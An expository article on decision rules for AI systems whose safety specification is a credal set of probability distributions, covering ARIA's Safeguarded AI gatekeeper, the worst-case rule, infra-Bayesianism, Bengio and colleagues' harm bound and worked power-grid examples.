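# Decision rules for an AI whose safety specification is a set of probability distributions

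## A safety limit that must hold for every distribution in a set

Decision theory is the study of how to choose among acts whose outcomes are uncertain. In its standard form, the decision-maker has one probability distribution over the possible states of the world and chooses the act with the highest expected value under it. Often the evidence does not single out one distribution. A grid engineer may have good reason to put the chance of a power surge between 10 and 50 per cent, but no reason to prefer any figure in that range. The engineer can then keep the whole range as a set of distributions and reason with all of them together.

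Some researchers in AI safety propose that an AI system may act only if the probability of harm stays below a limit under every distribution in a set. This condition rules out some acts but doesn't rank the rest, so the system also needs a decision rule. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) notes that machine learning in general needs a rule for acting on a set of distributions, and that the literature contains several. These can select different acts given the same numbers. The main ones are the worst-case, Hurwicz, smooth ambiguity, variational and minimax regret rules, together with two criteria, E-admissibility and maximality, that may permit more than one act.

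### Acts, distributions and expectations

An act is a single choice, such as running a power line at full load. A policy is a plan that assigns an act (or a lottery over acts) to every history of observations the system might have. The two are equivalent for a system that acts once, before observing anything.

Ambiguity, often called Knightian uncertainty after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty about which probability distribution is right, as with a die that someone has loaded in an unknown way. It differs from risk, where the distribution is known, as with a fair die. The usual way to represent ambiguity is with a credal set, a closed and convex set of probability distributions compatible with the evidence. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, so a smallest and a largest expectation exist when there are finitely many outcomes. Convex means that the set contains every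 weighted average of any two of its members. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) credits Isaac Levi's 1980 work with helping to establish credal sets as descriptions of a state of belief, and Peter Walley's 1991 work with providing one of the standard foundations for reasoning with them.

With a set in place of a single distribution, the expected value of an act becomes a range. If $X$ is the payoff of the act and $\mathcal{P}$ the credal set, the two ends of the range are

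$$\underline{E}[X] = \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} E_P[X], \qquad \overline{E}[X] = \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} E_P[X],$$

the lower and the upper expectation. Finding them is easier than it looks. An expectation is linear in the distribution, so its extremes fall at the corners of the set, and a list of the corners, or extreme points, is enough to describe a set that has finitely many of them. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) recommends this representation for classifiers that output credal sets, with the warning that the number of corners varies with the number of classes and the complexity of the prediction.

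*Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026) works through a small example in which a robot tries to advance from one point to the next, and each attempt succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. Using either the lowest or the highest probability for each of two attempts gives four combinations. Two of these lead to the same distribution over final positions, so the credal set is a triangle. The chance that both attempts succeed ranges from 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For larger problems, the paper's software uses gradient ascent or descent to search the set for the best or worst expected score, and also returns the probabilities that produce it.

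### The specification in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of research, began its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 under David Dalrymple, who also writes as davidad. Setting out the programme's thesis, Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, started from two ways in which developers already test AI models. In an evaluation they put a finite sample of questions to the model, estimate how often the answers are unsafe, and release the model if the rate is low enough. In red-teaming, skilled users try to provoke unsafe answers, and the developers release the model if the users find none. Neither method tells anyone much about situations outside the test. Dalrymple preferred a guarantee over an infinite family $I$ of plausible initial conditions $c$ of the environment:

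$$\text{for every } c \in I: \quad \Pr(\text{trajectory is unsafe} \mid \text{system}, c) \le \delta.$$

A trajectory is the whole course of events after deployment, and $\delta$ is the limit. Each condition $c$ has its own distribution over trajectories, so the family of conditions gives a family of distributions. Under the thesis, developers would deploy a system only with a proof of this statement, and a small trusted program would check the proof. Dalrymple called this arrangement a gatekeeper.

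The statement needs a world model and a safety specification. The world model is a mathematical description of the environment that can be used to derive the consequences of the system's actions. The safety specification formally defines what counts as harm and how probable harm is allowed to be. In Dalrymple's sample specification, there must be less than a one in ten thousand chance that someone suffers harm they would have avoided if the AI had done nothing.

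ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the April call for proposals on the programme's mathematics, asked for world models that combine probability with nondeterminism. A nondeterministic model lists several possible outcomes without assigning them probabilities. ARIA called credal sets an "elegant baseline combination" of the two, from which applicants could depart. It defined correctness as keeping the probability that deployment causes harm within a societal risk criterion for every model in a class. ARIA's reason was that probability alone does not adequately represent what the modellers do not know.

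The preference for credal sets predates the programme. In a footnote to *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a draft he has since marked as largely outdated, davidad explained them as an extension of interval arithmetic from ranges of numbers to convex regions. He added that mathematicians had rediscovered the theory many times under different names, and that convex sets had emerged as the canonical way to combine Knightian uncertainty with ordinary risk.

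Human behaviour is the clearest case for leaving some probabilities out of a world model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and open to inspection may be impossible to build. The modeller can instead specify a set of ways each person might behave and require the safety proof to cover all of them. The drawback is that the proof must also cover behaviour that nobody expects.

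The same paper has the most exact account of the format. It has four components:

- a policy $\pi$, which maps each history of observations and actions to a distribution over actions;
- a world model $m$, which maps each state and action to a set of distributions over the next state and observation, with a credal set as one possibility and a single distribution as a special case;
- a specification $\psi$, which maps a policy and a world model to a number between 0 and 1;
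- a verifier, an algorithm that computes or estimates that number.

A system qualifies as guaranteed safe if the verifier's result lies in some "permissible set". To express ARIA's criterion this way, let $\psi(\pi, m)$ be the largest probability of harm that the world model $m$ allows under the policy $\pi$, and let the permissible set be $[0, \delta]$. None of the four components is a payoff, and the definition gives no rule for choosing among policies that qualify.

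The programme has changed a good deal since 2024. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explained why he had stopped selecting a team for the machine-learning part. Frontier models had improved faster than he had expected, and he now thought that many of the capabilities the team was to develop would arrive without it. Nora Ammann later succeeded him as director, and he became technical adviser. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann moved the £18m earmarked for that work to mathematical tools for modelling and proof. She also judged a timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before, and made societal resilience the nearer-term aim.

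ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now begins its applications with cybersecurity. According to the programme's main page, ARIA dropped a planned call for applications in cyber-physical systems, such as power grids, and is backing eight security projects with £22m. The open call on its funding page is for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs.

The programme kept its treatment of uncertainty through these changes. Ammann still asks for a framework that hosts both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty, where Bayesian uncertainty is the kind that a probability distribution can express. Her example of a specification is still an upper bound on the probability of harm, relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. She lists moving from probabilistic to imprecise probabilistic models as one way the programme should widen its scope. Balancing an energy grid is also still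 an intended use, although funding currently goes elsewhere.

### The limit as a worst-case test

For a given act, the requirement that harm have probability at most $\delta$ under every distribution in the set is equivalent to a requirement on one number:

$$P(\text{harm}) \le \delta \ \text{ for every } P \in \mathcal{P} \quad \Longleftrightarrow \quad \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} P(\text{harm}) \le \delta.$$

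An act fails if its probability of harm exceeds the limit under even one distribution in the set, however many others satisfy it. An engineer who requires the limit to hold for every distribution has therefore adopted a worst-case attitude to ambiguity about harm before choosing any rule for payoffs. The alternative would be to weight the distributions and limit the average probability of harm, but that would reduce the set to one distribution and turn the ambiguity into risk.

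Insurers and financial regulators use tests of the same form. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), which treats rules for AI as bets offered to developers, defines a bet as marginally desirable if its worst-case expected gain over a credal set is non-negative, and likens this to checking a financial position against a set of stress scenarios. The harm limit is the same test applied to a bet that pays $\delta - H$, where $H$ is 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise. The bet's expected value under $P$ is $\delta - P(\text{harm})$, so its worst-case expected value is non-negative exactly when the act meets the limit. It makes no difference whether the set is convex, because if harm has probability at most $\delta$ under two distributions, it has probability at most $\delta$ under every average of them.

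A constraint of this kind separates acts that pass from acts that fail. A choice rule must also pick an act, or at least a shortlist, from those that pass. The constraint leaves that choice open partly by design. Dalrymple and colleagues want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, because a system that has met its target is no longer under pressure to optimise further, whereas an unbounded reward can always go higher. But something still has to determine what the system does. In the original thesis, Dalrymple wanted groups of stakeholders to use the proven bounds to make sure that benefits exceed risks "in expectation". Over a credal set, the expected benefit is a range, and the phrase leaves open which point of the range to use.

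A rule for payoffs could not replace the safety limit. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* points out that a rule may guard against ignorance of the true distribution and still accept a known, severe risk whenever the average outcome is favourable.

### A grid controller with three settings

An AI system controls a power line for one evening. The probability $p$ of a surge is between 0.1 and 0.5. The credal set contains one distribution for each value of $p$ in that interval, and its two corners are $p = 0.1$ and $p = 0.5$. The engineer who sets these endpoints may get them wrong. The system can run the line at full load, run it at reduced load, or shut it down and buy power from a neighbouring grid at a fixed price. The payoffs are in arbitrary units and exclude injury to people, which the safety limit covers separately. Harm can occur only after a surge, and its probability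 depends on the setting.

| Act | Payoff if surge | Payoff if no surge | Chance of harm, given a surge | Range of expected payoff | Range of P(harm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full load | 0 | 100 | 0.02 | 50 to 90 | 0.002 to 0.01 |
| Reduced load | 45 | 65 | 0.005 | 55 to 63 | 0.0005 to 0.0025 |
| Shutdown | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

The expected payoff of Full load is $100(1 - p)$, which is 90 at $p = 0.1$ and 50 at $p = 0.5$. For Reduced load it is $45p + 65(1 - p) = 65 - 20p$, which is 63 at $p = 0.1$ and 55 at $p = 0.5$. Shutdown's payoff is 60 whether or not there is a surge, so its lower and upper expectations are both 60.

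The probability of harm is $p$ times the figure in the fourth column, so an act satisfies the limit for every distribution if it does so at the largest $p$, which is 0.5. All three acts meet a limit of 0.015, but a limit of 0.005 excludes Full load, whose probability of harm reaches 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. An engineer using the single estimate $p = 0.2$ would have calculated 0.004 for Full load and allowed it under the 0.005 limit. Full load meets that limit only if $p$ is at most 0.25, and the evidence does not establish that.

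The controller has to pick one setting and cannot choose at random, because randomizing can satisfy a limit on probability without ruling out the excluded setting. If the controller tossed a fair coin between Full load and Shutdown, the probability of harm would be at most half of 0.01, which just meets the limit of 0.005, but the controller would still run Full load, the excluded setting, on half of all evenings. A specification meant to prohibit an act, rather than keep the overall chance of harm low, has to apply the limit to each act separately.

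### What the limit leaves open

Under the limit of 0.015, all three acts are available, and the credal set does not rank them. Full load has a higher expected payoff than Shutdown if $p$ is below 0.4 and a lower one if $p$ is above 0.4, and the interval contains values on both sides. The tighter limit removes Full load but still leaves no ranking, because the order of Reduced load and Shutdown reverses at $p = 0.25$. The harm figures do not provide a ranking either, because the test only checks whether each act meets the limit. Full load and Reduced load both pass under the looser limit, although Full load is four times as likely to cause harm in the worst case. Preferring the act with the wider safety margin would require an additional rule, which would always select Shutdown here.

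The limit may also rule out every act. Suppose switching to the neighbour's supply causes harm with probability 0.003 and the regulator sets the limit at 0.002. Then all three acts fail. The controller might take the act with the smallest worst-case probability of harm (Reduced load, at 0.0025), hand over to a human operator, or ask for a looser limit, but the specification does not determine which. Under Dalrymple's sample specification, doing nothing always passes. That specification counts only harm that inaction would have avoided, so the probability of harm from doing nothing is zero by definition. Inaction can still be dangerous, however. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose controller nobody can safely switch off in traffic, and conclude that such a system needs a trustworthy backup that can bring it to a safe state.

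Dalrymple described one design for that. Before each action, a verifier must certify that a simple backup controller will still very likely be able to return the system to safety after the main controller acts. If the certification fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over, and the certificate from the previous step covers it. This argument is an induction, so it needs a safe starting point, and there may be none if the credal set is too wide. According to a commenter on davidad's draft, the hope is that the set retains enough ordinary probability for some workable policy to pass, and enough of the worst case for any policy that conceals a danger to fail under at least one model. The commenter thought much of the difficulty lay in whether one set can do both, and that a small worked example would be the way to find out.

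A policy that meets the safety limit before an observation can fail it afterwards. Suppose the line has a sensor that sounds an alarm in 80 per cent of cases when a surge is coming and in 20 per cent of cases when none is. Before the evening starts, the policy "Full load, whatever the sensor shows" has a probability of harm of at most 0.01, which is within the limit of 0.015. If the alarm then sounds, updating each distribution by Bayes' rule moves the corner at $p = 0.1$ to about 0.31 and the corner at $p = 0.5$ to 0.8. Full load now has a worst-case probability of harm of 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016, which exceeds the limit.

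Both calculations are correct. The first averages over evenings with and without an alarm, while the second covers only evenings with one. A specification must define which probability it limits and how the set changes when evidence comes in, since updating every member by Bayes' rule is only one option. The guarantee in the 2024 thesis covers whole trajectories from deployment, so it uses the first kind of calculation. A verifier that must approve each action based on what the system has observed so far uses the second. If both are used, the run-time check can refuse the next action of a policy that already has a valid certificate.

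## Choosing the act with the best worst-case expectation

The worst-case rule gives every act one score, its lower expectation over the credal set, and chooses the act with the highest score:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} E_P[X_a],$$

where $X_a$ is the payoff of act $a$. Statisticians call the rule Γ-maximin, and economists call it maxmin expected utility. For the grid controller, under the limit of 0.015 that all three settings meet, the scores are 50 for Full load, 55 for Reduced load and 60 for Shutdown. The rule selects Shutdown.

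All three scores are the expectations at $p = 0.5$, so the controller ranks the settings as an expected-value maximiser with a surge probability of 0.5 would. This does not hold in general, because an act with a better outcome after a surge than without one would get its score from $p = 0.1$. There may then be no single distribution that reproduces the rule's ranking.

### What the axioms require

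Abraham Wald proposed a statistical ancestor of the rule in 1950, for problems in which the experimenter has no prior distribution or does not know it. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, worked out which preferences fit the rule. Their acts assign a lottery over outcomes to each state of the world, and they asked when a preference ordering over such acts has the form

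$$f \succsim g \iff \min_{P \in C} \int u(f)\, dP \;\ge\; \min_{P \in C} \int u(g)\, dP,$$

with a utility function $u$ and a closed, convex set $C$ of probability distributions. The answer is that an ordering has this form exactly when it satisfies five axioms. It must be complete and transitive. It must be continuous, so that mixing in a small enough chance of a very good or very bad act does not reverse a strict preference. It must be monotonic, so that an act at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. It must also satisfy certainty independence and uncertainty aversion, which are less familiar. The version that Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1989 has the same axioms, plus a sixth in both versions: the decision-maker is not indifferent among all acts. That one makes the set $C$ unique.

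A hedge shows what the two unfamiliar axioms require. Suppose the grid operator can buy a contract that pays 140 if there is a surge and 40 if there is none. The contract's lowest expectation is 0.1 × 140 + 0.9 × 40 = 50, the same as Full load's.

Certainty independence requires a preference between two acts to stay the same when the decision-maker mixes both, in the same proportion, with the same sure payoff. The controller prefers Reduced load (55) to Full load (50). Mixed half and half with a sure 60, they score 57.5 and 55, so it still prefers Reduced load. Classical expected utility requires the same for mixtures with any act, and the worst-case rule violates this stronger requirement. Half Full load and half contract pays 70 with or without a surge, so it scores 70. Half Reduced load and half contract pays 92.5 after a surge and 52.5 otherwise, which gives a score of 56.5. The preference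 reverses because the contract pays most when Full load fails. Gilboa and Schmeidler restricted the axiom to sure payoffs to allow this kind of hedging. They also thought that people can picture mixtures with a constant more easily than arbitrary mixtures, and so are less likely to reverse a preference when the mixture is with a constant.

Uncertainty aversion requires a mixture of two equally good acts to be at least as good as either. Under the worst-case rule, full load and the contract score 50 each, while half of each scores 70 because the mixture's payoff does not depend on the unknown $p$. An expected-utility maximiser who was indifferent between the two acts would also be indifferent between either act and the mixture.

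The proof constructs the set $C$ from the decision-maker's preferences. Preferences over sure lotteries fix the utility function, and the value of each act is the utility of the sure lottery that the decision-maker finds equally good. The axioms imply that adding a constant to an act's utilities adds the same constant to its value, and that the value of a sum is at least the sum of the values. For any act, a separation theorem then yields a probability distribution under which that act's expected utility equals its value and no act's expected utility is below its value. $C$ is the closed convex hull of all these distributions.

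A safety engineer starts with a credal set derived from evidence, whereas the set in the theorem summarises preferences that somebody already has, and it may be narrower than the evidence allows. The axioms show that a system following the rule is consistent in a specific sense, but they give an engineer who doubts uncertainty aversion no reason to accept it. Gilboa and Schmeidler introduced the rule as a possible explanation of how people bet on urns of unknown composition.

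*Objective and Subjective Rationality* uses the same set of priors to distinguish the two kinds of claim. Choosing one act over another is "objectively rational" if the first act's expectation is at least as high as the second's under every prior, and "subjectively rational" if the first act's lowest expectation is at least as high as the second's lowest. No grid setting has an expectation at least as high as another's under every prior, so the case for Shutdown rests entirely on comparing lowest expectations.

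### Conservatism as value forgone

Shutdown's expected payoff is 30 lower than Full load's at $p = 0.1$ (60 against 90) and 10 higher at $p = 0.5$ (60 against 50). The loss of 30 can serve as a measure of the controller's conservatism, which is the expected payoff its choice forgoes if the most favourable distribution in the set is the right one.

The rule compares only worst-case expectations, so it would still select Shutdown if Full load's expectation at $p = 0.1$ were 900, as long as its expectation at $p = 0.5$ stayed at 50. With the original values, an engineer who weighted every $p$ in the interval equally would expect 70 from Full load, 10 more than from Shutdown.

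Conservatism grows with the width of the set. The table centres the interval on 0.3 and widens it evenly.

| Interval for $p$ | Choice | Forgone at the lower end | Gained over Full load at the upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.35 | Full load | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 to 0.45 | Shutdown | 25 | 5 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | Shutdown | 30 | 10 |
| 0 to 0.6 | Shutdown | 40 | 20 |

Full load and Shutdown tie when the interval runs from 0.2 to 0.4. Just beyond that point the choice switches and conservatism jumps from 0 to 20, then rises by 1 for every 0.01 the interval widens at each end. The choice depends only on the upper end of the interval, while the lower end determines how much expected value that choice may give up.

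If the set is widened to contain every distribution, each act's score is its lowest possible payoff: 0 for Full load, 45 for Reduced load and 60 for Shutdown. Suppose Full load had a payoff of a million without a surge. With $p$ capped at 0.5, it would easily have the highest score, but with $p = 1$ in the set, it would score 0 and rank last. With a set this wide, an act with a guaranteed payoff ranks above any act that could yield less, however large that act's best payoff is.

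The rule favours inaction in this way only if the result of inaction is certain. If the neighbour's supply has a probability of failing between 0 and 10 per cent, and failure has a payoff of 0, Shutdown's score drops to 54 and the rule selects Reduced load. A designer who relies on the worst-case rule to make a system stop when in doubt therefore has to check how well the results of stopping are known.

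### The infra-Bayesian case for the rule

The most developed argument for the rule in AI safety comes from infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical framework for learning agents that grew out of Vanessa Kosoy's AI alignment research agenda. Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* sets out the simplest form, in which a hypothesis is a credal set instead of a single distribution and the agent chooses its policy by the worst-case rule. The general form also records value from possibilities that observation has ruled out, so that plans stay consistent over time.

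The argument starts from the premise that an AI acting in the open world cannot have a complete and true model of it among its hypotheses. The world contains the AI itself, along with people and other AI systems that may be just as complex, and no hypothesis class small enough to compute with can describe all of it exactly. Gelb, in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025), calls such an environment non-realizable. The strongest guarantees for Bayesian learners assume that the truth is among the hypotheses, and when it isn't, a Bayesian agent can become confident in something false. The premise that the true model is missing is hard to dispute for a general-purpose system, but it is weaker for a controller with one power line and one sensor.

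The next premise is that an agent can still have partial hypotheses that are true. For example, "the chance of a surge is between 0.1 and 0.5" can be true whatever causes surges, and the agent doesn't need to model the cause. Gelb describes a more elaborate version, in which an agent merges the detailed states of an environment into coarser ones and uses credal sets for the transitions between them. The agent then has a performance guarantee in the detailed environment while remaining agnostic about the details.

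From there the argument needs only arithmetic. If the true distribution $P^*$ lies in the set, then

$$E_{P^*}[X_a] \;\ge\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} E_P[X_a],$$

so an act's score is a guaranteed lower bound on its true expected payoff, and the rule selects the act with the highest guarantee. An operator who shuts the line down can count on 60, and neither of the other settings guarantees more than 55. Ranking acts by their upper expectations would provide no such floor. The floor is under the expectation, however, and not under the outcome: Full load has a guarantee of 50 and may still pay 0 tonight.

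The rule then rests on a value judgement that a higher guarantee is worth more than better results under distributions that may or may not hold. Kosoy justifies using the worst case by the guarantees it yields. If the agent can learn the hypotheses in its class and the environment satisfies one of them, in the long run the agent obtains at least the expected utility that hypothesis guarantees. The value judgement is persuasive where a single failure is irreversible. It is much less persuasive for an operator who runs the line every night for years, because the payoffs add up and the operator may be giving up 30 a night.

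The guarantee also depends on the premise about partial hypotheses. The true model no longer has to be one of the hypotheses, but it must lie inside one of the sets. If the real chance of a surge is 0.6, Full load is worth 40, which is 10 below its supposed guarantee. A designer can widen the set to make such failures less likely, but this lowers the guarantees and makes the AI more conservative.

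### Soares's objection and Kosoy's reply

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rejected the rule in a 2014 essay, *Knightian uncertainty*, arguing that it does not provide the caution that makes it attractive. In his Game of Drawers, a player must open drawer A or drawer B of a box without knowing which of two boxes it is.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99%: lose $1,000; 1%: win $99,300 (expectation $3) | win $2 |
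| Box 2 | 99%: lose $1,000; 1%: win $99,500 (expectation $5) | win $10 |

If the player's uncertainty about the box is ambiguity, drawer A scores 3 and drawer B scores 2. The rule selects drawer A, and the player loses $1,000 in 99 games out of 100. Soares expects that most people would open drawer B. A Bayesian with the same payoffs would open it if they assigned Box 2 a probability above one sixth. Soares thinks the problem is that the rule makes the player defensive about one kind of uncertainty but lets them gamble freely on the rest.

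The rule can also require an agent to refuse extremely favorable bets. Suppose a tennis match is already over, and the agent knows that the right credence in a win for Anabel is either 0 or 1 but has no idea which. The credal set then runs from 0 to 1, and a bet on either player has a worst-case expectation of losing the whole stake. An agent following the rule would therefore refuse to bet on either player, even at odds of a billion to one.

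Soares would put caution into the utilities instead. He prefers a sure $100 to a gamble that loses $898 on one face of a thousand-sided die and wins $101 on the others. The gamble has a slightly higher expected payout, but the extra money doesn't make up for the risk of losing $898. If the same figures were utilities, which would already account for how bad the loss is, he would take the gamble.

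This remedy works for the Game of Drawers under either rule. If the loss of $1,000 has a utility low enough to match most people's feelings, drawer A has a lower expected utility than drawer B in both boxes, so the worst-case rule selects drawer B too. The game shows that the rule is no substitute for an attitude to risk, but not that a player without probabilities for the boxes should act as if they had some. The tennis bet is more damaging to the rule, because no choice of utilities makes the rule accept it.

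Kosoy has answered a closely related complaint from a reader, who pointed out that nobody plans around the possibility of a stroke in the next few seconds. An infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over many hypotheses, each a credal set, rather than a single set for all its ignorance, and it takes the worst case only within each hypothesis. One hypothesis may cap the probability of a stroke, and the agent can learn that hypothesis and plan accordingly. On this account, the agent assumes the worst only about what it cannot find out, which answers Soares's charge that the rule forces an agent to play defensively forever, however benign its environment proves to be.

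With prior weights $w_i$ on credal sets $\mathcal{P}_i$, the score of an act becomes

$$\sum_i w_i \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_i} E_P[X_a].$$

Suppose the grid controller has two hypotheses. In settled weather, $p$ is between 0.1 and 0.2, and the three settings score 80, 61 and 60. In unsettled weather, $p$ is between 0.1 and 0.5, and they score 50, 55 and 60 as before. With weight $w$ on settled weather, Full load scores $50 + 30w$, which beats Shutdown once $w$ exceeds one third. A hypothesis under which every act has the same score, such as a meteor destroying the grid tonight, does not affect the choice because it adds the same amount to each act's score.

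The weights are ordinary probabilities, though, and the engineer in the original example had no basis for any. Putting weight $w$ on settled weather has the same effect as cutting the upper end of the interval from 0.5 to $0.5 - 0.3w$. Kosoy's reply therefore limits pessimism only as far as the designer can defend a prior over hypotheses or the agent can learn from repeated observations. In the tennis case, an agent that gives even a little weight to a hypothesis on which Anabel has a real chance will back her at a billion to one, but an agent with only the full interval will still refuse. An objector can also ask why an agent may assign weights between hypotheses but not within them. The infra-Bayesian answer is that an agent cannot represent hypotheses in enough detail to remove all ambiguity. This explains why some ambiguity must remain, but not how to decide which uncertainties should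 get weights.

### A harm bound from cautious but plausible theories

A designer who does have a prior can use it to decide how wide the set should be. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, apply this idea to the harm limit instead of the payoff. They picture a committee whose members hold different theories of the world. One member is right, and nobody knows which. If the right member is in a minority, the average prediction may badly understate the chance of harm, but the highest prediction cannot. Some theories fit the data much better than others, so the committee can dismiss the implausible ones before taking the highest prediction.

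To do this, rank the theories by their posterior probability given the data $D$. Keep theory $i$ if

$$P(i \mid D) \;\ge\; \kappa \sum_{j \text{ ranked at or above } i} P(j \mid D),$$

where $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, is the plausibility parameter (the paper's α). The bound for an action is the highest probability of harm under any theory kept. At $\kappa = 1$ only the most probable theory remains, and as $\kappa$ approaches 0 the set takes in more and more of them.

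The guarantee depends on how far the posterior of the true theory can fall. Bengio and colleagues use the fact that the reciprocal of this posterior does not rise over time in expectation, so if the true theory has prior probability $\pi$, its posterior ever drops below $\eta\pi$ with probability at most $\eta$. The sum in the condition above is never more than 1, so a theory whose posterior is at least $\kappa$ always stays in the set. If $\kappa < \eta\pi$, the true theory stays in the set at all times with probability at least $1 - \eta$, and the bound then holds for every action. The observations need not be independent. If they are independent and identically distributed, there is a simpler result in which, after enough observations, the single theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm is enough.

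In the grid example, let the theories be $p = 0.1$, $0.3$ and $0.5$, with posteriors 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Full load causes harm with probability $0.02p$.

| $\kappa$ | Theories kept | Harm bound for Full load | Under a limit of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.002 | allowed |
| 0.2 | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.006 | refused |
| 0.05 | all three | 0.01 | refused |

The posterior average of $p$ is 0.2, and a test based on it would also permit Full load. If each theory had a prior of one third and the designer wanted the bound to hold with probability 0.95, $\kappa$ would have to be below 0.017. The more theories share the prior, the smaller $\kappa$ must be and the more cautious the test becomes.

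Bengio and colleagues tested the bound on an "exploding bandit", a simulated choice among ten options with unknown average rewards. An episode lasts at most 25 choices and ends in an explosion if a reward exceeds a threshold, so the agent's goal conflicts with safety. A guardrail blocks any option whose estimated chance of explosion is above a limit. Over 10,000 episodes, the guardrail seldom blocked anything when $\kappa$ was near 1, and explosions were frequent. With $\kappa$ near 0 it blocked almost everything, and both explosions and rewards were low. Intermediate values gave results similar to those of a guardrail that used the posterior average. With 1,024 equally weighted theories, a 95 per cent guarantee needs $\kappa$ below about 0.00005, which is well inside the overcautious range.

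Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit on risk was 0.1 per choice. Taking a 0.1 risk 25 times gives a 93 per cent chance of at least one explosion, so a limit that seems strict for single actions can still allow a high overall risk.

The bound also requires the true theory to have some prior weight, the assumption that infra-Bayesians consider unrealistic. No matching result limits the overcaution. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still class harmless actions as harmful. Bengio and colleagues leave open how much this would hamper an agent.

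### Two experiments from 2026

Manish Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent for simple repeated choices, in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. In one test, the agent chooses between two arms that pay 1 or 0. The first pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism, possibly hostile, resets both probabilities before each pull. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. At worst it falls short of the better arm by 0.3 per pull (0.7 against 0.4), while a Bayesian agent whose prior favours the first arm can fall short by 0.5 (0.8 against 0.3). But a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also pull the second arm, so the infra-Bayesian agent outperforms only Bayesian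 agents with a badly chosen prior. It also learns nothing in this test, and would keep pulling the second arm however often the first one paid more.

The other test allows learning. One arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a "risky" world, the better arm is also a trap that sometimes gives a penalty of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is better but treats whether the world is risky as ambiguous. The Bayesian agents have priors over both. Regret is the expected reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for an agent that knows which world it is in.

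| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 4.0% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 65.0% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The last two rows show how much regret conservatism adds. In a safe world, each pull of the lesser arm adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 means that the typical infra-Bayesian agent pulled it 99 times, compared with once for the typical Bayesian agent.

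Judging by the figures, each run had 100 pulls, and each pull of the trap had a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe. Pulling the trap then gains 0.4 in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one, so even for a single pull, a Bayesian would avoid it if the chance of a risky world were above 4 per cent. The 65 per cent catastrophe rate comes from a prior that was wrong by a factor of 99 and lay below that threshold. Aryal and colleagues did not test milder errors, and a prior of 5 or 10 per cent might have prevented most of the damage. Their agent handles only small problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state.

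The second experiment adds the attitude to risk that Soares found missing from the rule. Timo Löhr and colleagues, in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, combine the worst case over a credal set with conditional value-at-risk, which is the average loss in the worst fraction $\tau$ of outcomes. If $L_a$ is the loss from act $a$, their rule is

$$\min_a \; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; E_P\big[\max(L_a - v,\, 0)\big],$$

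where the threshold $v$ is set so that only the worst losses count. In the Game of Drawers, the worst tenth of drawer A's outcomes are all losses of $1,000 whichever box it is, so a rule that looks at that tenth selects drawer B.

In the driving task, a simulated car can take a short route through three hazardous cells or a long detour. Each hazardous cell causes a crash with probability 0.1, so the short route ends in a crash on about 27 per cent of drives. Its expected reward is still higher, at 20.4 against 14 for the detour. The planner has to choose a route using past data that contain between 1 and 50 observations of each hazardous cell. If the data contain no crash in a cell, the estimated crash probability is 0, but the upper end of the credal set is 0.85 after one observation, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty.

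The planner with credal sets never crashed, however much data it had, and always earned 14. A planner that maximised expected reward under point estimates crashed on 27 per cent of drives and averaged 19.1. A third planner combined point estimates with the credal planner's tail-sensitive objective, and drove into the hazard when it had too little data to detect it. On a larger map, where the short route has a 13.5 per cent chance of a crash, this third planner became reliably safe only after 167 observations of each hazardous cell. The credal planner was safe there from the first observation and gave up a much smaller share of the reward than on the first map, earning 164 against 169.4.

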